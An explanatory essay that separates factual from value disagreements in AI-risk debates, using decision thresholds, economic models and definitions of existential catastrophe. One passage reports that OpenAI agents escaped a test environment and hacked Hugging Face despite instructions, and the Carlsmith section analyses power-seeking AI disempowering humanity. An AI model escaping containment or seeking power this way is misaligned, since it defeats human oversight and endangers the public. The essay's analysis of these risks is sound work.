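# Separating empirical from evaluative disagreement in public arguments about AI risk

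## Two kinds of disagreement about AI risk

AI risk is the harm that artificial intelligence may do to people, from biased hiring software to human extinction. Researchers, company executives, campaigners and politicians argue publicly about what AI systems will do, how bad that would be, and what anyone should do in response. They often respond to a claim about one of these questions with a claim about another. Suppose A says that AI may well end human control over the world's affairs, and B replies that the benefits are worth it. B sounds opposed to A but has not denied A's claim. B might think loss of control is very likely but worth accepting to cure diseases, or might think it is very unlikely. To contradict A, B would have to say that people will probably stay in control. A has only made a prediction and has not yet said that losing control would be bad, though nearly everyone will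 hear it that way.

### The kinds of claim

A made an *empirical claim*, which is about what is, was or will be the case. B made an *evaluative claim*, which is about how good, bad or acceptable something is. A *prescriptive claim* is about what should be done, and it normally rests on both of the other kinds. For example, someone who wants to pause AI development believes something about where development leads and thinks that outcome is bad.

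Empirical claims about AI differ in how they can be checked. Some concern present facts. Phillips (2026) recounts in *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* that in July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's software agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, despite explicit instructions to stay off the web. Investigators with access to the logs can establish what those agents did. Forecasts, such as the claim that some company will build an AI that outperforms all humans within ten years, cannot be checked until the date arrives. Causal claims concern what leads to what, including what a policy would bring about, and people who want the same thing can disagree about them. Justen observes in *A guide to the AI tribes* that nearly everyone in Washington wants the United States to stay ahead of China in AI. But they disagree about the effects of chip sales. Some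 would deny China advanced chips to preserve the American lead, while others would sell chips freely so that the world comes to depend on American technology.

A further kind of disagreement is over definitions. At the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump argued for calling frontier AI "super intelligence". Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, objected that such terms distort people's understanding and misdirect their concern. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, calling superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized" in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. Definitions of "AI" vary too. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that some defined AI by comparing its performance with a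 human's, and others by consciousness or self-awareness. Their search dates from September 2024, so the papers are older than the systems people now argue about, and the reviewers are themselves critics of this literature, but the problem they identify is real. Two people who disagree about whether "AI" could escape control may have different machines in mind. An experiment won't resolve that confusion, but they can agree on a definition or use a different word for each machine.

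### Belief and attitude

The American philosopher Charles Leslie Stevenson drew this distinction in *Ethics and Language* (1944). Disagreement in belief concerns "how matters are truthfully to be described and explained". Disagreement in attitude concerns whether to favor or disfavor them, and hence how to shape them. An attitude here is any state of being for or against something, such as a desire, plan or intention. Two people disagree in belief when their beliefs cannot both be true, and in attitude when their attitudes cannot both be satisfied.

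The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Charles Leslie Stevenson* includes an example close to the exchange between A and B. John's mother worries about the dangers of football and doesn't want him to play. John agrees with her about the dangers but wants to play anyway, so better injury statistics would not resolve their disagreement.

Most disputes involve both kinds of disagreement. In another of Stevenson's cases, a union wants higher wages and a company opposes them. They disagree in attitude, and they probably also disagree in belief, about how far the cost of living has risen or how much the company could pay and still make a profit. The dispute ends if they agree on a wage, even if some of these facts remain in doubt, but it continues if they agree on all the facts and still want different things. Attitudes also determine which disputed beliefs are relevant, according to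 a textbook summary of Stevenson from Oxford University Press. For example, someone who would welcome machines as humanity's successors has little reason to argue about whether the chance of that is 5% or 50%.

Stevenson built a larger theory on the distinction, in which moral judgments consist at least partly of attitudes. Many philosophers reject that theory, but they can keep the distinction. Someone who thinks it simply true that human extinction would be terrible can still grant that another person might accept every forecast and deny that extinction would be terrible.

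A factual disagreement about someone's attitudes is easily mistaken for a disagreement in attitude. Critics of AI companies, from the left and the libertarian right, accuse executives of talking up catastrophe to obtain rules that suit them (regulatory capture). This is an empirical claim about motives and effects, and lobbying records bear on it. Even if the claim is true, the catastrophe could still happen.

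The gap between facts and recommendations is called the is-ought gap. David Hume remarked in the 1740 volume of *A Treatise of Human Nature* that writers on morals pass from statements about what is to what ought to be without explaining how. On the usual reading, purely empirical premises cannot entail a prescriptive conclusion, so an argument from "AI may end human control" to "governments should stop it" needs an evaluative premise, stated or not.

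### The camps in late 2026

*Doomers and boosters* (2026), a guide by the news agency AFP published by eNCA, sorts people in the debate by mood into doomers, accelerationists and a cautious middle. It puts the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who thinks the warnings of existential danger are overblown, in the same camp as investors who regard technological advance as a fundamental good. It also leaves out people whose main concern is the harm AI already does. Four camps fit the public argument better, though many people belong to two of them or to none.

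**Those who fear loss of control** predict, with widely varying confidence, that companies will build systems more capable than people and be unable to control them. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) hold that any superintelligence built with current techniques would kill everyone. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton speak of a serious risk. People in this camp value human survival and self-government, and they give special weight to irreversible losses. Those with grimmer forecasts demand stricter measures, as the Cosmos Institute's *The five philosophical disagreements underneath every AI argument* describes. Bengio and Hinton want governments ready to license frontier development and to require pauses when worrying capabilities appear, and they want a third of laboratories' research budgets to go to safety. The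 protest group PauseAI wants an international agency and a ban on training runs above set thresholds until researchers have solved the control problem. MIRI wants a global treaty that enforces a shutdown.

In September 2026, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reviewed the year since the book of the same name appeared and discussed the escaped OpenAI agents prominently. The same month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced plans for a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced research until the country has a strict safety regime.

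People who share a fear of AI can still disagree about policy. In *Against SURA*, Alexander (2026) supports working for a global pause but argues against the view that each safety-minded company must stop on its own, whatever its rivals do. Alexander reasons that if the race continues without them, companies that stop give up a lead they could have used to make the technology safe. Both sides want humanity to survive, but they disagree about the causal effects of stopping unilaterally.

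**Those who stress present harms** mostly doubt the extinction forecast, and they object to its effect on the agenda. On the program Democracy Now (Goodman, 2026, *The Real Existential Risk Is AI Company CEOs*), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru says that executives market "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent and lobby for self-regulation to escape liability under existing laws. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, points to data centers, AI weapons and the enrichment of executives. This camp values fairness, accountability and a wider spread of power, and gives priority to people whom AI is hurting now. It asks for enforcement of existing law and for the ordinary methods of risk assessment. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, distinguishes real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims",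 according to the institute's *Press* page.

People in this camp can drop the doubt about extinction and keep their other views, and some have. Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, has campaigned for years against AI in surveillance and warfare. Its *don't trust the AI bros. But take the danger of AI seriously* (2026) calls for strict regulation both for harm already done and for harm to come. Phillips, writing for the left, makes a similar case against those who dismiss every alarm as "criti-hype", criticism that inflates the product it attacks. Neither had to give up a value to take this position, because the doubt about extinction is a forecast, which they either dropped or never shared.

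**Those who want faster development** predict abundance. They believe AI can solve problems that no one has yet solved, and that each year of delay means deaths it would have prevented. The investor Marc Andreessen is their best-known advocate. The Cosmos Institute says they see acceleration as a moral imperative. They also fear that governments will use AI rules to extend their own power and that large companies will use them to drive small ones out of business. They want as little regulation as possible, and in 2025 allies of David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, tried twice to have Congress stop the states from regulating AI.

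Part of this camp disagrees with the others about values, and no forecast would resolve that disagreement. The early theory of "effective accelerationism", spread by an anonymous account called BasedBeffJezos, treats the growth of intelligence in the universe as what matters, and its author expected consciousness to move to non-biological bodies. Justen reports that the author called this outlook "post-humanist". For someone who holds it, A's warning about the end of human control might not be bad news. The milder versions that Andreessen and others popularized are far more common. Justen writes about this view as an outsider, and discloses that the journalism center where he works receives money from Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety.

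**Those who expect ordinary technological change** follow Narayanan and Kapoor, who compare AI to electricity and the internet. Narayanan and Kapoor predict transformative effects, but over decades, because businesses and institutions adopt new methods slowly. They present this as the median outcome and give no probabilities. They value human control too, and want institutions to shape the technology. They recommend policies that reduce uncertainty and build resilience, the capacity to absorb unforeseen shocks. They reject drastic measures against superintelligence because they think these would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be normal. Unusually, they state that their thesis, "AI is normal technology", is a description of current AI, a prediction and a prescription, so a reader can accept the description and reject the advice.

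The word "normal" has drawn criticism. Audrey Watters (2026), a critic of educational technology, gave a talk on refusing it altogether, published as *Refusing "Normal Technology"*. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) conceded that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been the better title, since they had never meant "nothing to see here". Their forecast has also changed. In that guide they held that their framework would stand even if AI began to improve itself. By July 2026, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended it as correct "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, and named recursive self-improvement, AI building better AI, as one that might overturn it. The forecast now comes with a condition that would defeat it, as an empirical claim should.

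### What could settle each kind

The normal-technology camp and the loss-of-control camp have fairly similar values, since both want people to stay in charge. They disagree mostly about forecasts and causes, so evidence can narrow their dispute. In 2021 the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo published a detailed picture of what AI would look like in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that his predictions about the technology proved very accurate, and Kokotajlo conceded that his predictions about its social effects mostly pointed the wrong way. They could agree on this without bargaining. Disagreement about extinction is harder to settle, because nobody would be left to confirm a correct forecast and the evidence beforehand is always indirect.

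The Cosmos Institute maintains that most AI debates "aren't really about evidence", because they concern futures nobody has seen and people fill the gap with philosophy or tribal loyalty. This is a plausible account of how people form their views. But several of the disagreements the institute lists, such as whether AI will replace workers or help them, are forecasts, and they don't become conflicts of values because the evidence is incomplete in 2026.

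A conflict of values needs a different procedure, such as negotiation between the union and the company or a vote by citizens. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, which has more than 71,000 signatures, combines this kind of procedure with a scientific one. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will do it safely and controllably, and also "strong public buy-in". Even if scientists agreed that it would be safe, the public could still refuse, just as John's mother might if football became much less dangerous.

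Negotiation can also succeed while the facts remain in dispute. Trade unions, the conservative Institute for Family Studies and PauseAI all endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which is about keeping humans in charge of AI. Steve Bannon and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Rand Paul opposed the moratorium on state AI laws alongside Sanders and Elizabeth Warren, and they didn't have to agree on what AI would do. The Senate rejected the moratorium 99 to 1 in July 2025.

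## How a probability and a value judgment combine into a policy view

A precaution against AI risk uses money or time or restricts freedom, so it is worth taking only if it prevents enough harm. Deciding whether it does requires both a forecast and a value judgment. A little algebra shows how the two combine and why people can agree on a policy while disagreeing about both.

### The action threshold

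Let p be the probability of some harm and L the loss if it happens, so that the expected loss is pL. A precaution costs C and removes a share r of the risk, which leaves a probability of (1 − r)p. People pay C whether or not the harm would have come. The precaution is therefore worth taking when

(1 − r)pL + C < pL,

which simplifies to

p > C/(rL).

The right-hand side is the *action threshold*, the probability of harm above which a person thinks the precaution is worth its cost. If the loss is 100 times as bad as the cost, the threshold is 1% for a precaution that removes the whole risk and 2% for one that removes half of it. Both p and r are empirical. The ratio of C to L is mostly evaluative because it compares how bad two things are, though words for the loss, such as "catastrophe", often both describe and evaluate it.

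*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a 2023 study by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports forecasts of p, the probability that AI would cause extinction or a comparable collapse by 2100. The median was 20% in a group of worried experts and 0.12% in a group of skeptics. Suppose A holds the 20% forecast, B holds the 0.12% forecast, and a precaution would remove the whole risk (r = 1). If A and B share a threshold, their policy views are as follows.

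| Shared threshold | Loss compared with cost | A (20%) | B (0.12%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 2,000 times | favors the precaution | favors the precaution |
| 5% | 20 times | favors the precaution | opposes it |
| 30% | 3.33 times | opposes it | opposes it |

A's forecast is more than 160 times B's, but this difference affects their advice only when the threshold lies between 0.12% and 20%. With a threshold of 0.05% or 30%, either could adopt the other's forecast and give the same advice. Thresholds also vary with the precaution. Requiring companies to report serious incidents places little burden on them, so A and B might both support that rule and still disagree about a worldwide shutdown.

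Some of the skeptics in the study had low thresholds. One forecaster wanted the same policy response to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, since both "easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Another called a 1% risk high. The first forecaster is right about any precaution with a threshold below 1%, but wrong about more burdensome ones. Removing a 25% risk is worth 25 times as much as removing a 1% risk, and a shutdown with a threshold of 10% would make sense at 25% but not at 1%. The forecaster's remark also doesn't settle what to do about a 0.12% risk.

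One way to set a threshold is to use what governments already pay to save lives. The Stanford economist Charles Jones does this for the United States in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's output per person. By the same arithmetic, removing B's 0.12% risk would be worth $12,000 per person. That figure is on the high side, because B's risk is spread over the decades to 2100 and some of today's Americans will have died of other causes by then. The method also fails for large risks, because removing A's 20% risk would be worth $2 million per person, which most people could not pay.

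Jones compares spending on AI risk with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. In most of the scenarios in Jones's model, spending at least 1% of output every year on reducing AI risk is worthwhile even if future generations are given no weight. The United States was acting under pressure in the pandemic, and many Americans think it did too much, so its response is only a rough guide to how much they would endorse giving up to reduce AI risk.

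### Agreeing for opposite reasons

A and B need not share a threshold. Suppose A thinks the loss would be 3.33 times as bad as the precaution, perhaps because A cares mainly about people alive today and expects a ban to harm them greatly. A's threshold is then 30%. B thinks the loss would be 100 times as bad as the precaution, so B's threshold is 1%. For A, the precaution prevents an expected loss of 20% × 3.33C, or 0.67C. For B, it prevents 0.12% × 100C, or 0.12C. Both figures are below C, so A and B both reject the precaution.

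A and B both reject the precaution, A because the loss isn't bad enough and B because it isn't likely enough. A minister who heard only their conclusions would miss this difference and think the matter settled. If A is right about the probability and B is right about the loss, the precaution prevents an expected loss of 20C, far more than it costs. If the minister averages their estimates, the probability is 10.06% and the loss is 51.67C, which gives an expected loss of 5.2C, still well above the cost.

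The French philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin used the term *spurious unanimity* for cases where people prefer the same option for conflicting reasons. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), Mongin imagines a poor country that could have a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbor. Some of its people want their old way of life to end and expect the bridge to end it. The rest want to keep that way of life and expect the bridge to leave it alone while adding a little convenience. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that an outside funder should not treat their agreement as a reason to build it.

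Support for faster AI development can have the same structure. A post-humanist who hopes that machines will replace people might think this 80% likely, while an investor who hopes that people will stay in charge might think that 80% likely. Each sees an 80% chance of getting the future they prefer, so both support faster development. Mongin proves that such cases are common in the standard theory of rational choice. Whenever two people assign different probabilities and rank some pair of outcomes in opposite orders, there are options on which they will agree for opposite reasons.

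Mongin examines the Pareto principle, a basic assumption of welfare economics that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should prefer it too. A committee may want to follow this principle while forming its own probabilities and values and acting on them consistently. If its members differ on both, then under fairly general conditions it can always respect their unanimous preferences only by adopting one member's probabilities or one member's values outright. It cannot satisfy a slightly stronger version of the principle at all.

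It doesn't follow that the minister should adopt the precaution. As Mongin points out, spurious unanimity gives an observer no reason to accept either the shared view or its opposite. The 5.2C comes from using ordinary averages. With geometric means (the square root of the product of the two numbers), the combined probability is 1.55%, the combined loss is 18.3C, and the precaution prevents only 0.28C. In this model, geometric means never overturn a unanimous verdict, while ordinary averages can overturn a unanimous no but never a unanimous yes. So the minister has to choose a method of averaging or decide whom to believe about what, and A and B's agreement doesn't settle that choice.

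Their agreement is also fragile, because either of them could end it by persuading the other. A will switch sides if B persuades A that the loss would be 100 times as bad as the precaution, and B will switch if A persuades B that the probability is 20%.

Conflicting reasons among voters do not make a vote illegitimate. Mongin distinguishes the Pareto principle from democratic sovereignty, under which a unanimously elected president takes office whatever the voters' reasons were. The Senate's vote against the moratorium on state AI laws likewise counted regardless of the senators' reasons. But when voters' reasons conflict, their vote is weak evidence that the policy is wise, and their coalition may split over the next bill.

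Even agreement on a forecast can mislead when people have private evidence. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn that holds many black balls and a few white ones, and each sees only their own. Both draw white. Each assumes that the other probably drew black, so both say that the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. An observer who knows the setup can work out from their estimates that both drew white, which makes the number even. Similarly, if two AI companies each had a serious incident, kept it quiet, and assumed the other had none, both would say that there had probably been only one. In the urn example, the two people correct their mistake once they hear each other's estimates.

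### The same risk under different values

Two economic models show how much a policy view can change when only the value judgment behind it changes. In one of them, from Jones (2023), *The A.I. Dilemma*, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% risk of human extinction for each year of use. Jones made up the 1% for illustration. The policy question is how long people should keep using the AI.

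The answer depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. Economists call this the curvature of utility and represent it by γ (gamma). When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, however rich people already are. When γ is 2, well-being has a ceiling. Jones values a year of life in the United States today at about six times a year's consumption. With γ at 2, no amount of wealth can raise that value above about seven times today's annual consumption.

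It is optimal to keep using the AI until a year of life is worth g/δ times a year's consumption, where g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly extinction risk. Here that ratio is 10. With γ at 1, the value of life rises slowly and reaches this threshold only after consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, with an accumulated extinction risk of 33%. With γ at 2, the value of life reaches the threshold when consumption has risen by just 57%, which takes four and a half years, with an accumulated risk of 4%.

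In a second version, the whole risk comes at once, when people first adopt the technology, and Jones calculates the highest risk worth taking. The table gives the accepted risk of extinction in both versions.

| γ | 1% risk a year, 10% growth | One-time risk, 10% growth | One-time risk, 10% growth, death rate halved | One-time risk, unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 for one-time risks) | 33% | 35% | 57% | 93% |
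| 2 | 4% | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Only γ changes down each column, and the accepted risk falls steeply. The forecast of AI's benefits changes across the last three columns. Unlimited consumption makes little difference when γ is 2. It would raise the value of life from 6 to 7, which could justify a risk of at most one in seven. Ordinary growth of 2% a year would deliver half of that gain anyway, which lowers that limit to one in fourteen, or 7.1%. Halving the death rate matters much more, because extra years of life don't lose value the way extra consumption does.

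Forecasts of the risk still matter a great deal. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ falls to 5. A year of life is already worth more than that, so for all three values of γ the best choice is never to start. Someone with γ at 1 would go from accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction to accepting none.

How well a given γ fits people's choices is partly an empirical question, but using γ to decide how much extinction risk a society should run is a value judgment. With γ at exactly 1, any risk short of certain annihilation would be worth taking for unlimited consumption, a result Jones openly judges "unappealing". Giving more weight to future people can lower or raise the accepted risk. If AI brings unlimited consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, the accepted risk falls toward zero as future people count for more, because there is more to lose. If AI also halves the death rate,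 giving the future almost full weight raises the accepted risk above 90%, because future people would live longer too.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom asks whose lives should count. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only people who already exist, who have on average about 40 years left. If superintelligence reduced everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately, with a probability x of killing everyone, raises their life expectancy when

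(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

that is, when x is below about 97%. If successful AI would extend the remaining 40 years only to 60, the limit is 33%. Bostrom likens the decision to risky surgery for a condition that is otherwise fatal.

Bostrom leaves future generations for later work, but mentions an earlier argument that, once they count, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they reduce existential risk. A simple extension of the inequality shows why. Suppose that humanity, if it survives, will keep its present size for another 100,000 years with or without superintelligence, and that every future year of life counts equally. That adds 100,000 years per living person to both sides:

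(1 − x) × (1,400 + 100,000) > 40 + 100,000.

The limit drops from 97% to 1.3%, and with a million years it drops to 0.14%, barely above B's forecast. A superintelligence that prevented other catastrophes would raise these limits, but A, who forecasts 20%, would still launch at once when counting only living people and refuse when counting their descendants. An earlier paper, *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021), similarly found that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk.

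In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom also models waiting for safer AI. In three of his cases, the risk of catastrophe is 50% and no amount of safety research can reduce it. If all years of life count equally, launching immediately is best for existing people. If a year of life counts for 3% less with each year that passes before it arrives, never launching is best. If life after a successful launch would also be twice as good, launching immediately is best again.

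### People who refuse the trade

In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls the accelerationism he finds in Bostrom's paper "abhorrent" given present circumstances. Someone who reacts this way may just be forecasting a higher risk or counting more people, in which case the models still apply. But some people reject the idea that any probability of extinction is acceptable in exchange for wealth or longer lives.

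A more coherent version of their view than making L infinite is to choose whichever policy makes extinction least likely and consider cost only to break ties. An infinite L would lower the threshold to zero, so any risk would justify any precaution. But every policy, including a pause, leaves some chance of extinction, so every policy would have an infinite expected loss and the model could not rank them. People who rank policies by extinction risk first have no threshold, but they depend on forecasts more than anyone else, because no saving can make up for even a tiny increase in risk.

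Others object to how a risk arises. A person who takes consent seriously might reject a 0.1% risk that a company imposes yet accept a 1% risk that voters have chosen. Assigning a separate L to each case would reproduce these verdicts without explaining them. Opponents of precautions can have absolute limits too. Someone who believes that no government may monitor the world's computers would oppose a ban that required such monitoring, whether the risk was 0.12% or 20%.

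In both models, extinction is also treated as a sum of individual deaths. In Jones's, a 10% chance that everyone dies is as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people don't see it that way, and that their view could lead to lower accepted risks. Bostrom notes that x could stand for the expected share of people who die. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97 of every 100 people and give the rest 1,400 years each would pass the first test, though almost nobody would accept it. Bostrom doesn't recommend it either. The 97% is only the point at which average life expectancy breaks even, and later versions of the model give more weight to the worse off and less to the later years of very long lives. Still, expected years of life leave out things people care about, such as whether humanity continues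 and whether some die for the benefit of others.

### Precautions with uncertain effects

The algebra treats C and r as known, but in real policy disputes both depend on forecasts. Suppose two people agree that the risk is 20% and that the loss would be ten times as bad as the cost of a pause. If the first thinks a pause would remove the whole risk, their threshold is 10% and they support it. If the second thinks it would remove only 30% of the risk, their threshold is 33% and they oppose it. They share the same values and the same estimate of the danger, but disagree about how well a pause would work.

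A pause could also increase the risk, and Bostrom lists many ways this might happen. Development might move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military programs. Computing power might accumulate during the pause and make progress more explosive when it ends. A pause that came too early might look pointless and make people less willing to pause later, when it would help. If effects like these outweigh the benefits, r is negative, and no value of p, however high, justifies the pause. Alexander makes this kind of argument against companies stopping on their own.

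Bostrom's simplest model of waiting also implies an action threshold. It counts only existing people's expected years of life and assumes that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. If that share is 10%, waiting is worthwhile only when the initial risk is above about 19%, so A would wait, but only for about eight months. If it is 50%, the threshold is about 3.4%. The thresholds differ only because the forecasts of how fast research will go differ.

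The harm from delay includes lost benefits, such as lives that AI would have saved. Bostrom counts about 170,000 deaths a day, but how many of them AI would prevent, and how soon, is another forecast. That forecast is linked to the forecast of risk because, as Jones observes, the AI that could raise living standards most is also the most likely to be dangerous. Someone who thinks the technology is overhyped should therefore lower both p and the part of C that consists of lost benefits. If C consists entirely of lost benefits, and both p and C fall by half, the verdict on the precaution stays the same.

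## Whether estimates of AI risk can be free of values

The action threshold compares a probability with a ratio of losses. Forecasters can supply the probability and leave the losses to others only if the forecast doesn't already contain a judgment about how bad the outcome would be. Many forecasts of AI risk do contain one, because they use *mixed terms*, words that both describe and evaluate. Someone who calls a flood a catastrophe, for example, is saying both that there was a lot of water and that it did terrible harm. When a forecaster gives the probability of an AI "catastrophe", or a company promises a "safe" system, listeners need to know what the speaker considers terrible or acceptable.

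Some philosophers of science argue that values enter even a neutrally worded estimate, because someone has to decide how much evidence is enough.

### Competing definitions of existential catastrophe

In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) defines an existential catastrophe as either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the "permanent and drastic destruction ...". The first part is close to a plain description, because "premature" means before humanity has developed nearly all the technology it could. Bostrom counts every such extinction, even one that would be fairly harmless under some theories of value. The second part depends on what is "desirable", and Bostrom acknowledges that what people regard as a risk at all depends on an evaluation.

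Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". The definition omits the word "desirable", but Ord means potential for a good future. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), treats definitions with and without the word as essentially equivalent and asks what "potential" could mean. If it means the best future that is still possible, then a world dictatorship with a 1% chance of falling destroys no potential, though it surely ought to count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves concludes that potential has to mean expected value, the average value of all possible futures weighted by their probabilities. On that reading, nobody can estimate the chance of an existential catastrophe without first judging the value of entire futures.

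Rosenberg and colleagues avoided this in their 2023 forecasting study. They counted an event as an existential catastrophe if humanity went extinct, if world GDP stayed below $1 trillion a year (in 2022 dollars) for at least a million years, or if the human population stayed below 1 million for that long. Either collapse had to begin before 2100. World GDP was about $100 trillion in 2022, so the economy would have to shrink by about 99% to meet the GDP condition. The table shows how each definition classifies some imaginary outcomes.

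| Outcome | Bostrom and Ord | 2023 study |
|---|---|---|
| War leaves 500,000 people alive, and their numbers never recover | Yes | Yes |
| All humans die and conscious machines flourish | Depends on how good the machines' future is | Yes, if "humanity" means human beings |
| Machines rule forever over billions of comfortable people | Depends on the value of self-government | No |
| A dictatorship keeps billions of people in misery forever | Yes, on almost any values | No |
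| A world government freezes technology near its present level forever | Yes for Bostrom, who calls this permanent stagnation | No |

The last row, where technology is frozen, matters for AI policy. Bostrom's examples of what a mature civilization could build include superintelligent minds, so a ban on superintelligence that lasted forever might count as an existential catastrophe. Supporters and opponents of a permanent ban could then both say they were trying to prevent an existential catastrophe.

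Under the 2023 definition, people who want opposite things can agree on which futures count as existential catastrophes. Nobody could confirm a million-year slump until a million years had passed, but two forecasters at least know that they are estimating the same thing. However, the definition leaves out permanent tyranny and a comfortable life under machine rule, which many people fear as much as extinction. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of harms from AI, including a halving of the population and average self-reported well-being below 4 out of 10. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics' median forecast for these was 30% and the worried experts' was 40%, which is far closer than their forecasts of existential catastrophe by 2100. Some of that convergence is due to the longer period rather than the wider definition.

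The choice of the 2023 definition also depended on values. Greaves points out that anyone who replaces an evaluative definition with a descriptive one relies on their own view of which cases matter. But someone who would have chosen other cases can still answer the question as asked. Greaves doubts that descriptive definitions are clearly better for discussion among people with different values. Under a descriptive definition, they agree on which events count but disagree about how bad those events are, and under an evaluative one the reverse is true. Descriptive definitions are better for comparing forecasts, though. If two people both say 5% but only one of them counts machine rule, their figures match only by coincidence, because they cover different events.

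Another way to handle a mixed term is to say whose values it refers to. Bostrom's earlier paper *Existential Risks* describes the victims of a terminal risk as either annihilated or unable to live "the sort of life they aspire to". What people aspire to is a fact about them, and a forecaster can estimate it without sharing their aspirations. The same approach helps with a danger in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, that AI might give some group the power to create a future it wants but most other people would consider catastrophic. Nobody can give a neutral probability that this future would be a catastrophe, but "most people alive in 2026 would reject the result" is an empirical claim, though it is hard to check because few people know what they would think of a very strange future.

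### Carlsmith's six premises

A well-known estimate shows how much a single evaluative step can matter. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021) divided the argument for catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Carlsmith was then at Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
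|---|---|---|
| People can afford to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand what power would do for them | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy such systems | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
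| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith multiplied the probabilities of six premises and rounded the result to 5%. The first five premises are loosely worded forecasts. The sixth, that the outcome would be an existential catastrophe, is at least partly a value judgment, because Carlsmith follows Ord in defining "existential catastrophe" as an event that drastically lowers the value of the futures open to civilization. Someone who would welcome AI successors could accept all five forecasts but give the sixth premise a probability of 20%, which would lower the total to 1.1%.

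The 20% figure is invented, but such people exist. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, described intelligent machines as humanity's descendants in *Mind Children* (1988). In a 2023 talk called *AI Succession*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, urged people to prepare for the succession from humanity to AI and not to fear it. The early effective accelerationists are also examples.

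The sixth premise contains forecasts too. Carlsmith lists several reasons someone might be optimistic about a future run by machines: intelligent minds might converge on similar goals as they understand more, the machines might be conscious and happy, or they might partly share human aims. Two people who care only about happiness could give very different figures because they disagree about whether machines can be happy. A third person, who thinks people should decide their own future, might answer 95% even if certain that the machines would be happy. Carlsmith has some sympathy with that position, and thinks that sharing power with AI may turn out to be right, but that people should choose it knowingly rather than have it forced on them by systems they have lost control of.

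So readers can't tell from a bare 95% or 20% what its holder believes or wants. It would help to replace the sixth premise with two questions: what the machines would do with the future, and how good or bad that would be. Another option is to stop at the 5.4% chance that humanity permanently loses power. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI via Misaligned Power-Seeking* (2023) lists permanent disempowerment and existential catastrophe as separate claims, and Carlsmith says the probability of disempowerment seems "less ambiguous in meaning".

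Leaving the evaluation inside the probability can also lead people to count it twice. Suppose someone accepts the 5.4% and thinks that disempowerment has a 20% chance of being terrible, with a loss 100 times the cost C of some precaution, and otherwise does no harm. The average loss from disempowerment is then 20C. A precaution that removed the whole risk would prevent an expected loss of 5.4% × 20C, or 1.08C, so it is just worth taking. Starting from the 1.08% chance of a terrible outcome gives the same answer, since 1.08% × 100C is also 1.08C. But if this person hears "a 1.08% risk of catastrophe" and multiplies it by 20C because machine rule might not be so bad, their optimism lowers both the probability and the loss. The result is 0.22C, and the precaution no longer seems worth taking.

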